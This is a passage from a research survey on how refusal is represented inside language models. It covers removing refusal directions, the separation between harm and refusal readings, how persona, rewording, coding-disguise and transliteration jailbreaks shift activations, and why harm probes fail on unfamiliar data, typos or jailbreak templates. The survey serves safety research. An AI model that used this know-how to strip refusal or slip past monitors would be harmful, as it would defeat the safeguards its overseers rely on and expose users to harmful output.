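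The same study has some of the best evidence that refusal directions aren't specific to one network. Bosco and Srinivasan used a rotation to align the activations of Llama-3.1-8B with those of Falcon-Mamba, then applied it to Llama's refusal direction. Removing the resulting direction from Falcon-Mamba raised harmful compliance from 10.5% to 44%, about as much as removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction. Removing a random direction rotated in the same way had no such effect.

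Many parts of a model jointly produce the refusal direction. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, removed it from the outputs of selected attention and MLP blocks instead of from the residual stream. In four models, removing it from 28–48% of the blocks before the chosen layer reproduced 88–101% of the usual effect. About half of the coordinates accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3-4B and a Mistral model, removing the direction only from the remaining blocks still had some effect, which suggests those models store the signal redundantly.

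Training seems to influence how many dimensions refusal occupies. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced the refusal direction of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to the first words of the refusals in its training data. Because those openings were repetitive, training pushed the activations in a few similar directions. In controlled fine-tuning experiments, more varied openings could spread the changes over more dimensions and make refusal harder to remove. If this holds for larger models, a compact refusal direction is partly a by-product of how developers write refusals, and two models that refuse equally often could have quite different geometry.

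The activations may not divide along a flat boundary. According to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025) found that refusal activations form a complex curved surface. They used UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in a few dimensions and can distort distances, so their finding is weaker evidence about the shape of the boundary than an intervention would be.

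### When the model reasons before answering

All the directions described so far relate to models that start answering straight after the prompt. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning that becomes part of the input for their answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested how this affects steering in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused and used a difference-in-means direction to steer it away from refusal.

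| Steering while the model answers | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39–43% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

The 39% and 43% come from directions estimated at the end of the instruction and at the end of the reasoning, respectively. The other steered runs used the end-of-instruction direction. With the original chain of thought in place, steering failed more often than it succeeded, so the written reasoning evidently helped maintain the refusal. In the last row, the model answered without steering, but reasoning written under earlier steering still led it to comply with nearly half the requests.

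The 70% is hard to interpret on its own because it comes from a single model, for which answering without any reasoning is unusual. But *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found a compatible result in four models without steering them. For each of 2,446 prompts, the researchers sampled five chains of thought and five answers from each chain, then scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Fixing the chain of thought roughly halved the average spread of scores in the two DeepSeek models, from 0.21 to 0.11 in the Llama version. In gpt-oss-20b, the spread fell from 0.045 to 0.003.

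Small groups of answers tend to show less spread anyway, so individual prompts are better evidence. One prompt asked the Llama version for instructions on identity theft. Of five chains of thought, two led to full compliance and three to refusal, and repeated answers from each chain always agreed. The first sentence often determined the outcome. When the researchers started the reasoning with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average score over 15 runs was 0.98. When they started it with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", every run ended in refusal.

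All these runs used the same prompt. With causal attention, later tokens can't affect earlier activations, so the activations at the end of the prompt were also the same. A measurement taken there, however accurate, could at best have predicted how likely a run was to fail, but not which runs would.

The researchers chose such prompts because their outcomes varied, while many other prompts always led to refusal. The decisive point also differs between models. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome formed gradually during the reasoning. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* cites Yin and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models detected harmful intent early but triggered refusal only at the very end.

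Removing a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models, but less reliably than in models that answer immediately. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%. A direction can therefore influence refusal in a reasoning model, but it is harder to separate from the model's other abilities.

### A lever without a region

Pushing along a controlling direction changes whether the model refuses. The experiments establish this well for safety-triggered refusal in open models of moderate size, so the direction does not merely accompany refusal in those cases. Premise 1 also requires a region that contains the failures and excludes the safe cases.

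In the toy model, the x direction passes both causal tests, but a prompt's projection onto x doesn't by itself determine whether the model refuses. Prompts at (3, 3) and (3, 0) have the same projection, yet the first is refused and the second is answered. Moving along x also overstates the distance to the boundary. From (3, 3) it takes 2 units, while the shortest route, along the diagonal, is about 1.4. A successful push along a known refusal direction therefore gives only an upper limit on the flip distance, as does any other change that succeeds.

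The toy model has a boundary that covers every case. In real models, no single known direction seems to provide such a boundary, given Llama-2's dependence on its system prompt and the refusals that remain after a direction is removed.

A more basic difficulty is that the examples used to find the directions contain almost no failures. Arditi and colleagues compared harmless instructions with harmful ones, nearly all of which their models refused. Joad and colleagues compared harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. Both comparisons are between two kinds of correct behaviour, so they can't show where harmful requests that the model answers would lie.

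## Why recognising harm and refusing it come apart

To refuse harmful requests selectively, a model must represent them differently from harmless ones, so a prompt near the harmful cluster may be one that it reliably refuses. Distinguishing recognition of harm from refusal requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses, which the refusal experiments lacked.

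### Four combinations

The model may represent a request as more or less harmful, and it may refuse or comply. Each combination has a typical example:

| Represented harm | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| High | A plain request for bomb-making instructions | The same request, with the model told to play a character who has no rules |
| Low | A question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program | A request for a cake recipe, or a harmful request disguised as a programming task |

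Harmful compliance appears in both cells on the right. In the upper cell, the model represents the request as harmful but answers anyway. In the lower cell, the model represents the disguised request as ordinary programming, so this failure falls in the same cell as most of the model's normal use.

A count of refusals can't show which of these failures occurred. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains that the repair depends on the failure: a model that has lost the representation of harm needs more or better safety data, but if the representation is intact and unused, the repair has to target how the model uses it.

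### Two places to read a prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. They noticed that models could stop refusing a harmful instruction when the formatting tokens after it were missing. The instruction hadn't changed, so part of the refusal apparently forms at those tokens. The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. Both positions have access to every word of the instruction.

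They sorted plain requests, with no jailbreaks, into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The two groups that the models handled correctly, refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, gave them two clusters at each position. They then checked which cluster the mishandled requests were closer to.

At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the models had answered lay closer to the refused harmful requests than to the answered harmless ones. Harmless requests that the models had refused lay closer to the answered harmless requests. At the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, both results reversed. The centroid margin would therefore put the same answered harmful request on the unsafe side at the end of the instruction and on the safe side at the end of the prompt.

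We can call an activation's position between the harmful and harmless examples its harm reading when measured at the end of the instruction, and its refusal reading when measured at the end of the prompt. The second name may be inaccurate. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises the possibility that activations at the end of the prompt still cluster by harm, and that the model's mistakes are requests whose harmfulness it misjudged.

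The harm reading also has a practical weakness, because the last token of an instruction is whatever the user typed last. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that every harmful instruction in the AdvBench dataset ended with a full stop, while almost none of the harmless comparison prompts ended in punctuation. A classifier could tell the two sets apart from final punctuation alone with an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before taking measurements. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) stopped using the harm direction as a comparison for the refusal direction after results for the harm direction varied sharply with the data used to train the models.

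### Separating harm from refusal by steering

To find out what the two readings represent, Zhao and colleagues defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between the mean representations of harmful and harmless instructions, taken at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding the harmfulness direction also made the models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions had different effects.

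They therefore changed what the model had to answer. After each instruction they added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Zhao and colleagues give these two illustrations:

| Instruction | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
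| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bomb example is more informative. Adding the refusal direction made the model answer that the request could not cause harm. A direction representing harm should produce the opposite answer. We would expect this result from a direction that promotes words of refusal, such as "No".

The same fact weakens the cake example. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" as a sign that the refusal direction did not change the model's judgement of harm. But a push toward refusal-like words would also produce "No", even if that judgement had changed.

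A later replication had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, added a harmfulness direction to Qwen2.5-14B and reversed 33% of its answers. The same test initially reversed 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. When the Llama test was repeated with steering vectors of matched length and a random direction for comparison, the harmfulness direction reversed none and pushed answers toward "safe". There is therefore good causal evidence that this direction controls judgements of harm in some models, but not in every model where it separates harmful from harmless prompts.

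### When the model changes and the prompt stays the same

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions by training them further on examples of compliance. The models' behaviour reversed, but their harm readings barely changed. On the project page, Zhao and colleagues report that the refusal readings changed little either, although in the paper's abstract they make this claim only for harm. If both readings stayed nearly the same while refusals disappeared, neither reliably predicts the behaviour of a model that someone has tampered with.

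Removing the refusal direction from a model's weights barely changes how well a harm direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer fitted harm directions in small models from four families, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples for each. The versions with refusal removed separated the prompts about as well as the ordinary chat versions, with AUROC differing by at most 0.003. A detector built on a harm direction would therefore rank requests almost the same way in a model that refuses most harmful requests and in one that answers them. Because it measures how harmful the request is, an operator would need another way to estimate the risk that the model fails.

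Even in an unmodified model, the same harm reading can lead to refusal or compliance. Reblitz-Richardson inserted text into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B. This text came after the prompt, so it left the prompt's harm reading unchanged. In small samples, text arguing that a request was harmful made the model refuse all seven harmless requests tested, and text arguing the opposite made it comply with six of ten requests it had previously refused.

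### How separate the two directions are

In GPT-OSS-20B, the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction at a later position, with a cosine similarity of 0.16. The harmfulness direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, with means about five standard deviations apart. When Reblitz-Richardson estimated both directions at the end of the instruction, the similarity (after rescaling the coordinates) was 0.977, largely because the two sets of examples overlapped. Within the model's reasoning, it was 0.49, so the 0.16 applies only to the first pair of measurements.

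*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity between the harm and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and separated most clearly between layers 20 and 28. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with no peak in the middle.

A low cosine doesn't prove that the model has two separate concepts. Llorente-Saguer computed two directions from the same labels and the same layer, one using the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt and the other using the values at the final token. The directions were about 73° apart, a cosine of 0.29. These measurements can't show whether the two directions reflect separate features or one feature measured in two ways. The steering test, where it works, is better evidence that the concepts are separate.

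To test how much refusal depends on the model's representation of harm, Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of closely matched requests that called for opposite moral judgements and copied part of the activation from one request to the other. The copied part was either a single harm direction or a wider set of directions related to morality. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how much of the full effect on refusal and on moral judgement carried over.

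| Model | Effect on refusal, harm direction only | Effect on refusal, wider moral set | Effect on moral judgement, wider moral set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 33% | 24% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 54% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 85% | 79% |

In OLMo, widening the set beyond harm had no further effect on refusal but a large effect on moral judgement. In Llama, refusal depended on moral content that the harm direction did not capture. Qwen's result fell between the two and was inconclusive, and the evidence that refusal depends on harm in GPT-OSS was only correlational. The samples were small. OLMo's figures come from 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for a related measure of the gap between judgement and refusal included zero. If the difference between models is real, the same harm reading could correspond to quite different refusal behaviour in Llama and OLMo.

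Llama also showed an asymmetry that is hard to explain with any simple notion of distance. At layer 16, making the content more harmful moved the activation toward refusal, but making it less harmful had no reliable effect. Changes in both directions worked at earlier layers, which suggests that refusal was already determined by layer 16.

### What jailbreaks change

Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks lowered the refusal reading overall, while the harm reading of some jailbroken prompts stayed high. Chua and colleagues plotted successful jailbreaks on both readings at once. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, three classes of jailbreak landed in different places:

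| Prompt | Harm reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| Harmful request with a persona for the model | High | Low |
| Harmful request reworded to sound acceptable | Below that of harmless prompts | Raised |
| Harmful request hidden in a coding task | Close to that of harmless prompts | Close to that of harmless prompts |
| Harmless request | Low | Low |

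Surprisingly, the model complied with the reworded requests despite a raised refusal reading. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are less clear, because one part of the paper reports moderate to high readings on both axes for reworded requests and another reports a negative harm reading. The coding tasks lay close to harmless prompts in both models.

Chua and colleagues then looked at activations during the first 32 tokens of the response. Responses to the persona and reworded prompts now lay close to ordinary harmful responses, with high readings for both harm and refusal. Responses to the coding tasks had moderate readings. They plotted each group at the token where its readings peaked, which may make the effect look stronger than it is. Still, the result suggests that models can fail to represent a request as harmful but represent their own output as harmful once they have started responding.

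*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) tested more directly whether jailbreaks work by reducing represented harm, using 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and seven chat models. Successful jailbreaks lowered represented harm in most of the models, but larger drops didn't consistently come with higher success rates. Rewriting requests as poems caused one of the largest drops but succeeded on only 30–63% of requests, depending on the model. On Qwen1.5-14B, a persona jailbreak with a smaller drop succeeded about 96% of the time.

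They also ran a causal test. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the change it made to the activations, then subtracted this vector while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously worked. On Vicuna-13B, the success rate fell from 100% to an average of 2%. When they removed the harmfulness direction from the vectors before subtracting them, 48% of the jailbreaks still worked. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 66% working, so most of the original vectors' advantage over a random one came from their harmfulness component. On MPT-7B, however, removing that component made almost no difference, with 5% of jailbreaks working when the full vectors were subtracted and 7% when the component was removed first.

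These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, because a jailbreak can lower a prompt's measured harmfulness and still leave it closer to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. They also rule out the simple explanation that jailbreaks work better the more they hide harm. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may represent the harm without this triggering a refusal, or that its training to follow instructions may override the refusal.

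### Meaning that the model can recover but does not use

A model can stop refusing a request without moving closer to giving a harmful answer. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) gave ten models harmful requests in their usual script and in rewritten forms, such as Arabic in Latin letters. On average, the models refused 93% of the requests in Arabic script and 25% of the same requests in Latin letters.

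The models could often identify the meaning of the rewritten requests. Bin Safi gave them each request with four similar candidate meanings and measured which one they assigned the highest probability. Qwen3-4B chose correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but refused only 5% of the same kind of request. Across the models and scripts where this test was valid, models failed to refuse 82% of the requests whose meaning they could identify.

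The models rarely gave harmful help either. When requests were in Arabic written in Latin letters, 64% of responses were off topic. Only 1% of the 12,000 responses across all scripts contained specific and usable harmful content. When the model first converted the request back into its usual script and then answered the converted version, refusals increased in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. For Gemma-3-4B on romanised Hindi, the refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%.

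The multiple-choice test shows that a model can recover a request's meaning when asked, but the model may not have represented the request as harmful while producing the irrelevant answer. The study therefore doesn't establish which of the table's four combinations these requests belong to. It does show that a model can give an irrelevant answer instead of refusing or complying, and in that case the model may be far from both refusing and giving dangerous help.

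### Naming what the distance is to

Premise 1 is that failures occupy a region of their own. The evidence here means that researchers have to specify whether they are measuring distance to harmful requests, to refusals or to harmful output. A persona jailbreak can move a prompt away from refusal while keeping it near other harmful requests. Rewording a request can move it away from harmful requests while the response moves toward harmful output. In either case, a "distance to unsafe" could rise or fall depending on which examples and tokens the researchers used.

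Suppose we plot each prompt's readings as (harm, refusal), scaled so that the average harmless prompt is at (0, 0) and the average refused harmful prompt is at (1, 1). A persona jailbreak at (1, 0.1) and a wrongly refused harmless question at (0.1, 1) are both 0.9 from the average refused harmful prompt, even though the first is a safety failure and the second is excessive caution.

One fix is to keep both coordinates and raise an alarm when harm is high and refusal is low. This would separate the two cases in the example, and some evidence suggests it would help in practice. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard from the harm reading alone. They report that it was right on 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

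The advantage doesn't hold on plain English prompts, where Llorente-Saguer found that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, Latent Guard caught 58% of harmful requests and Llama Guard 3 caught 93%. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing the monitors with the model's behaviour at the same false-alarm rate. A harm reading is useful to an operator only if it adds information that the model's refusals don't already provide. This result doesn't settle whether combining a harm reading with a refusal reading would work better.

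Training that ties the two readings together offers stronger support for the reply. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that harmful prompts and responses would produce high readings on both directions. The average success rate of four jailbreak methods fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced it to 15.7%, but made the model refuse 23.9% of harmless prompts on one test, compared with 3.5% for the new method. The new method also penalised changes to the model's answers to harmless prompts, so tying the readings together may not explain all of the improvement.

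Measuring both harm and refusal still doesn't place failures in a separate region. According to Zhao and colleagues, wrongly refused harmless requests have low harm readings and high refusal readings. In Llama-3.1-8B, successful reworded jailbreaks had the same combination, but the model complied. The studies used different models and scales, so the two kinds of failure might not overlap on a shared plot, but these two measurements alone give no reason to expect them to separate. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) compared harm directions with directions that separate successful attacks from failed ones. The two were only weakly aligned, and the success directions, which are more closely tied to the model's safety failures, varied more between models and attack methods.

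Readings taken during the response would catch some of the failures that prompt readings miss, but only once the model has begun to fail. Disguised coding tasks are even harder to detect. On the toy scale they might sit at (0.1, 0.1), about 0.14 from the average harmless prompt and 1.27 from the average refused harmful one. The coupling method reduced their success rate on Llama-3.1-8B only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the tasks having no signal along either direction for the training to strengthen. An alarm based on these two readings would also go off for many ordinary prompts if its threshold were low enough to catch such tasks.

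## Whether a boundary learned from examples holds on new inputs

Premise 2 is that a boundary learned from examples also holds for new inputs. A good score on more prompts from the training sources can't establish this, because a monitor in use will receive prompts from sources that nobody sampled. Most tests on new sources label prompts rather than answers, so an error usually means that the monitor misclassified a prompt, not necessarily that the model gave a harmful answer.

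### A collapse on unfamiliar prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, applied to the last token's activation at the last layer. Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, one harmful and one harmless.

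They then trained probes on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three other datasets. These are the accuracies for two Llama models:

| Model | Harmful training prompts | Familiar data | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) | Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 86.0% |
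| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 94.6% |

Each of the three new datasets contains only one class, so these figures depend on the threshold. But combining the HarmBench and Dolly results shows that moving the threshold would not have made two of the probes useful alarms. The probe in the first row caught 29% of HarmBench and wrongly flagged 14% of Dolly. A stricter threshold can only lower both numbers, so the probe could not have caught more than 29% at any false-alarm rate up to 14%. The 70B probe trained on the same datasets caught 13.0% and wrongly flagged 14.4%, which is no better than flagging prompts at random.

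Wang and colleagues ran three further experiments to find the cause. In the first, they replaced the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases. These still scored 84–100% on familiar data, mostly above 95%. A classifier can therefore score well on familiar data without representing harm, though this alone doesn't show that the probes relied on word counts.

The second, more direct experiment used GPT-4o to make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on Alpaca and HarmBench classified only 21% of the cleaned HarmBench prompts correctly, flagging the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts to change their form as well, accuracy rose to 98%. The probe had evidently learned a good deal about how HarmBench prompts are phrased.

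The probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts from the XSTest test set that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in every dataset tested, including HarmBench. The models can tell these prompts apart, so the probes failed because of what they learned to pick out of the activations.

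### How much depends on the training set

Wang and colleagues also tried probes on the first and middle layers of three models, and these never detected more than 46% of AdvBench. The poor results therefore can't be blamed only on the last layer, where activations are close to becoming predictions of the next word. Other kinds of classifier did about as badly on the cleaned prompts.

The training data is a more serious limitation. With one harmful and one harmless dataset, a probe can learn to separate them by any difference between them, not just harm. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of instructions. A probe could do well partly by distinguishing questions from instructions, but it would then tend to classify harmful instructions as harmless.

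A control in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) shows how strong such dataset effects can be. A middle-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts in the same benchmark with an AUROC of 0.933, but it also separated two harmless collections of text with an AUROC of 0.792. A probe at an earlier layer separated the two harmless collections better (0.866) than it separated harmful from harmless prompts (0.643).

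Similar probes do much better on the same benchmarks when trained on different data. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained final-token probes on Llama-3.1-8B and two other models, using the training set of an existing safety system called SafeSwitch. The probes caught 96–100% of HarmBench prompts and over 99% of AdvBench prompts. They also flagged 23–36% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so alarming words still caused false positives.

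Wang and colleagues conclude that probing inherently learns superficial patterns. Doda's results make that hard to accept, at least as an explanation for the fall to 29%. Wang and colleagues' experiments do show that a boundary fitted to two sources can be almost useless on a third, and that testing on familiar data does not reveal this.

Training on more sources helps, but probes still do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets and reached an AUROC of 0.998 on familiar data. When they held out one dataset at a time, AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 across five probe designs, and accuracy fell from over 99% to 77–81%. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found that larger training sets narrowed the gap between training and held-out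 performance. Its probes transferred well between English and Chinese versions of the same tasks, so a change of language may not be the hardest kind of shift.

How well a probe works on new inputs also depends on the harmless examples in its training data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) added "clean twins", which are harmless examples matched to the ones that contained attacks. In applications the probes hadn't trained on, this reduced the false alarm rate on such twins from 57% to 22%. Because the surrounding conversation now appears with both labels, the probes can't use it to predict the label.

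### Holding out whole benchmarks

Sim and Park ran a broader test on nine chat models and seven safety benchmarks. Their detector, Geometry-Lite, takes the centroid, neighbour and linear margins at every layer, summarises them in 39 numbers and feeds those to a simple classifier. On new prompts from the same benchmarks, its average AUROC was 0.955, compared with 0.941 for the best single-layer probe. On three benchmarks they had chosen in advance as a hard subset, its average was 0.883.

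Both figures come from benchmarks that were also in the training data, so they barely test premise 2. When Sim and Park trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, average AUROC fell to 0.898, with scores from 0.763 on BeaverTails to 0.996 on XSTest. When they held out each of the three hard benchmarks in turn, the average was 0.821, and the detector caught only 29% of harmful prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate. These results are far better than the worst ones in *False Sense of Security*, but too weak for a safety alarm.

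The 39 numbers describe three aspects of how the margins vary with depth, and Sim and Park tested each on its own:

| Information used | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, hard benchmarks held out |
|---|---|---|
| Position relative to the boundary | 0.954 | 0.821 |
| Movement toward the unsafe side between layers | 0.900 | 0.781 |
| Shape of the path, such as where it first crosses | 0.851 | 0.690 |
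| All of these | 0.955 | 0.821 |

Movement carries some information on its own, but adding it to position raised the share of harmful prompts caught on the hard held-out benchmarks only from 29.8% to 30.4%. Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones mainly by staying on the unsafe side through many layers. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use position as a measurement.

Sim and Park also compared the three margins:

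| Margin used | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, hard benchmarks held out | Caught at 5% false alarms, hard benchmarks held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.883 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Neighbour | 0.942 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Linear | 0.950 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

The centroid margin, which uses only the class means, performed worst on familiar benchmarks and best on hard unfamiliar ones. Its lead over the linear margin on those hard benchmarks was small, and the linear margin was slightly ahead across all seven held-out benchmarks, at 0.882 to 0.874. But the centroid margin's performance dropped much less from familiar to new data.

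### Why class means can hold up better

Sim and Park measured how far each margin separated the two classes by dividing the gap between the class means by the spread within each class. When the hard benchmarks were held out, the linear margin's separation was 2.80 on the training benchmarks and 0.85 on the held-out ones. The centroid margin's was 1.05 and 0.96. Nearly all of the linear boundary's advantage was specific to the benchmarks it was fitted to.

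Suppose, for example, that two independent features distinguish the classes in training. One reflects harm, and its class means differ by 2, with a spread of 2 within each class. The other is a quirk of phrasing in the training benchmarks. Its class means differ by only 0.25, but its spread is 0.1, so it separates the training classes more reliably.

If the features follow bell curves, the best linear classifier weights each one by its gap divided by its squared spread. That gives harm a weight of 2/4 = 0.5 and the quirk a weight of 0.25/0.01 = 25. The difference in means uses the gaps themselves as weights, which are 2 and 0.25. Now suppose that in a new benchmark the phrasing no longer differs between harmful and harmless prompts:

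| Direction | Separation in training | Separation on the new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 2.69 | 0.37 |
| Difference in means | 1.02 | 1.00 |

The optimised direction relied on the quirk because it worked so well in training. The difference in means gave it little weight because the gap between the two groups' averages was small. With thousands of coordinates and a few thousand prompts, many such quirks are likely.

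Class means can still be unreliable. The difference in means would also depend on a misleading feature if that feature differed greatly between the classes, as it might if the harmful examples were all much longer than the harmless ones.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. It reduces each prompt's path through the layers to seven numbers, which leaves less room for learning quirks of the training examples. In four tests of transfer between datasets, its detector lost a smaller proportion of its performance than either of the two comparison methods.

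### Evidence before the last token

A boundary may also fail because the probe reads the wrong place. Doda wrapped harmful requests in jailbreak templates. The final-token probes caught about 95% of the plain requests in each of the three models, but after wrapping they caught 87% in Mistral-7B, 72% in Llama-3.1-8B and 64% in OLMo3-7B. Widening the probes' internal layer so they could combine more features didn't reliably help.

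In 279 of the missed jailbreaks, Doda could locate the original request inside the template and apply the same probe there, and the probe classified all 279 as harmful. By the end of the prompt, the template had moved the activation to the safe side of the boundary.

The obvious fix, taking the highest score from any token, caught every jailbreak but also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. There is no reason to expect a probe fitted to final tokens to give sensible scores in the middle of a sentence. Doda got better results with a statistical model of how activations change from token to token, fitted only to the plain training prompts. This model caught 97–98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6–15% of the XSTest prompts.

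Reasoning models show a similar pattern. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) used activations from the prompt and chain of thought to predict whether the final response would be harmful. Its labels describe the response, so it comes closer to predicting failure than the studies that label prompts do. Last-token probes had an average AUROC of 0.720, while probes that pooled tokens by taking the maximum of each internal feature reached 0.925. Pooling probably worked here because the researchers trained the probes with it, whereas Doda applied it to probes trained without it.

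Pooling did not make probes reliable on new datasets. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained pooled probes on one dataset, WildGuardMix, and tested them on another, Aegis, AUROC ranged from 0.307 to 0.875 across seven models and was below 0.5 in the two Gemma models. Even with the same training data and method, a boundary can transfer well in one model and do worse than chance in another.

Reading a single token also makes a probe sensitive to typing errors. When David and colleagues added about three ordinary typos per message, mostly near the end, the share of malicious prompts the probe caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC fell only slightly, by less than 0.006.

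Their measurements also show why raw distance can be misleading. At the end of the message, the activations of two unrelated prompts differed by an average angle of 34.6°. Replacing a final question mark with a slash turned the activation by 26.4°, about three-quarters as much, even though the request stayed the same. The effect of a typo fades within about ten tokens, so David and colleagues added a short fixed text after the message and read the activations there. This recovered 95% of the lost detection.

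### When the model plays a character

Researchers usually estimate directions while the model acts as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) tests whether those directions stay the same when a prompt gives the model another persona. It re-estimated directions for traits such as assertiveness under each persona and found that they differed materially. Probes also varied in how well they worked, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas.

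This result suggests that a harm probe could fail under role-play for reasons unrelated to the request's topic or wording. It doesn't show that this happens, because these traits aren't harmful compliance. Persona jailbreaks would be an obvious test.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a preference direction learned from the default assistant was more stable, shifting the model's choices under all six personas tested. But on open-ended prompts, it seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. A direction can therefore still influence the model under a new persona but promote different behaviour.

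### Detectors with broader training

A boundary between safe and unsafe text is easy to find in many settings. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear classifier on a single layer separates the two in eight domains and 16 languages other than English. Separating the classes in each setting is a weaker result than finding one boundary that works in all of them.

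The detector SIREN, from *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the stronger result. It averages activations over all tokens, selects the most informative coordinates from every layer and combines them in a small neural network. Jiao and colleagues trained it on seven safety benchmarks that include both prompts and responses. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 85.6 to 86.7 out of 100 across four models. Separate safety models built on the same four scored 70.7 to 83.4.

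That comparison favours SIREN because it had trained on other examples from those benchmarks. A better test of premise 2 is Think, a set of reasoning traces from other models that people had labelled for safety violations. SIREN had not trained on reasoning traces, but its 8-billion-parameter version beat the corresponding safety model by an average of 11.2 points. SIREN also detected harmful content while text was still arriving, without training for that task. Combining layers seems to help, since the best single-layer probes scored about eight points lower on the original benchmarks.

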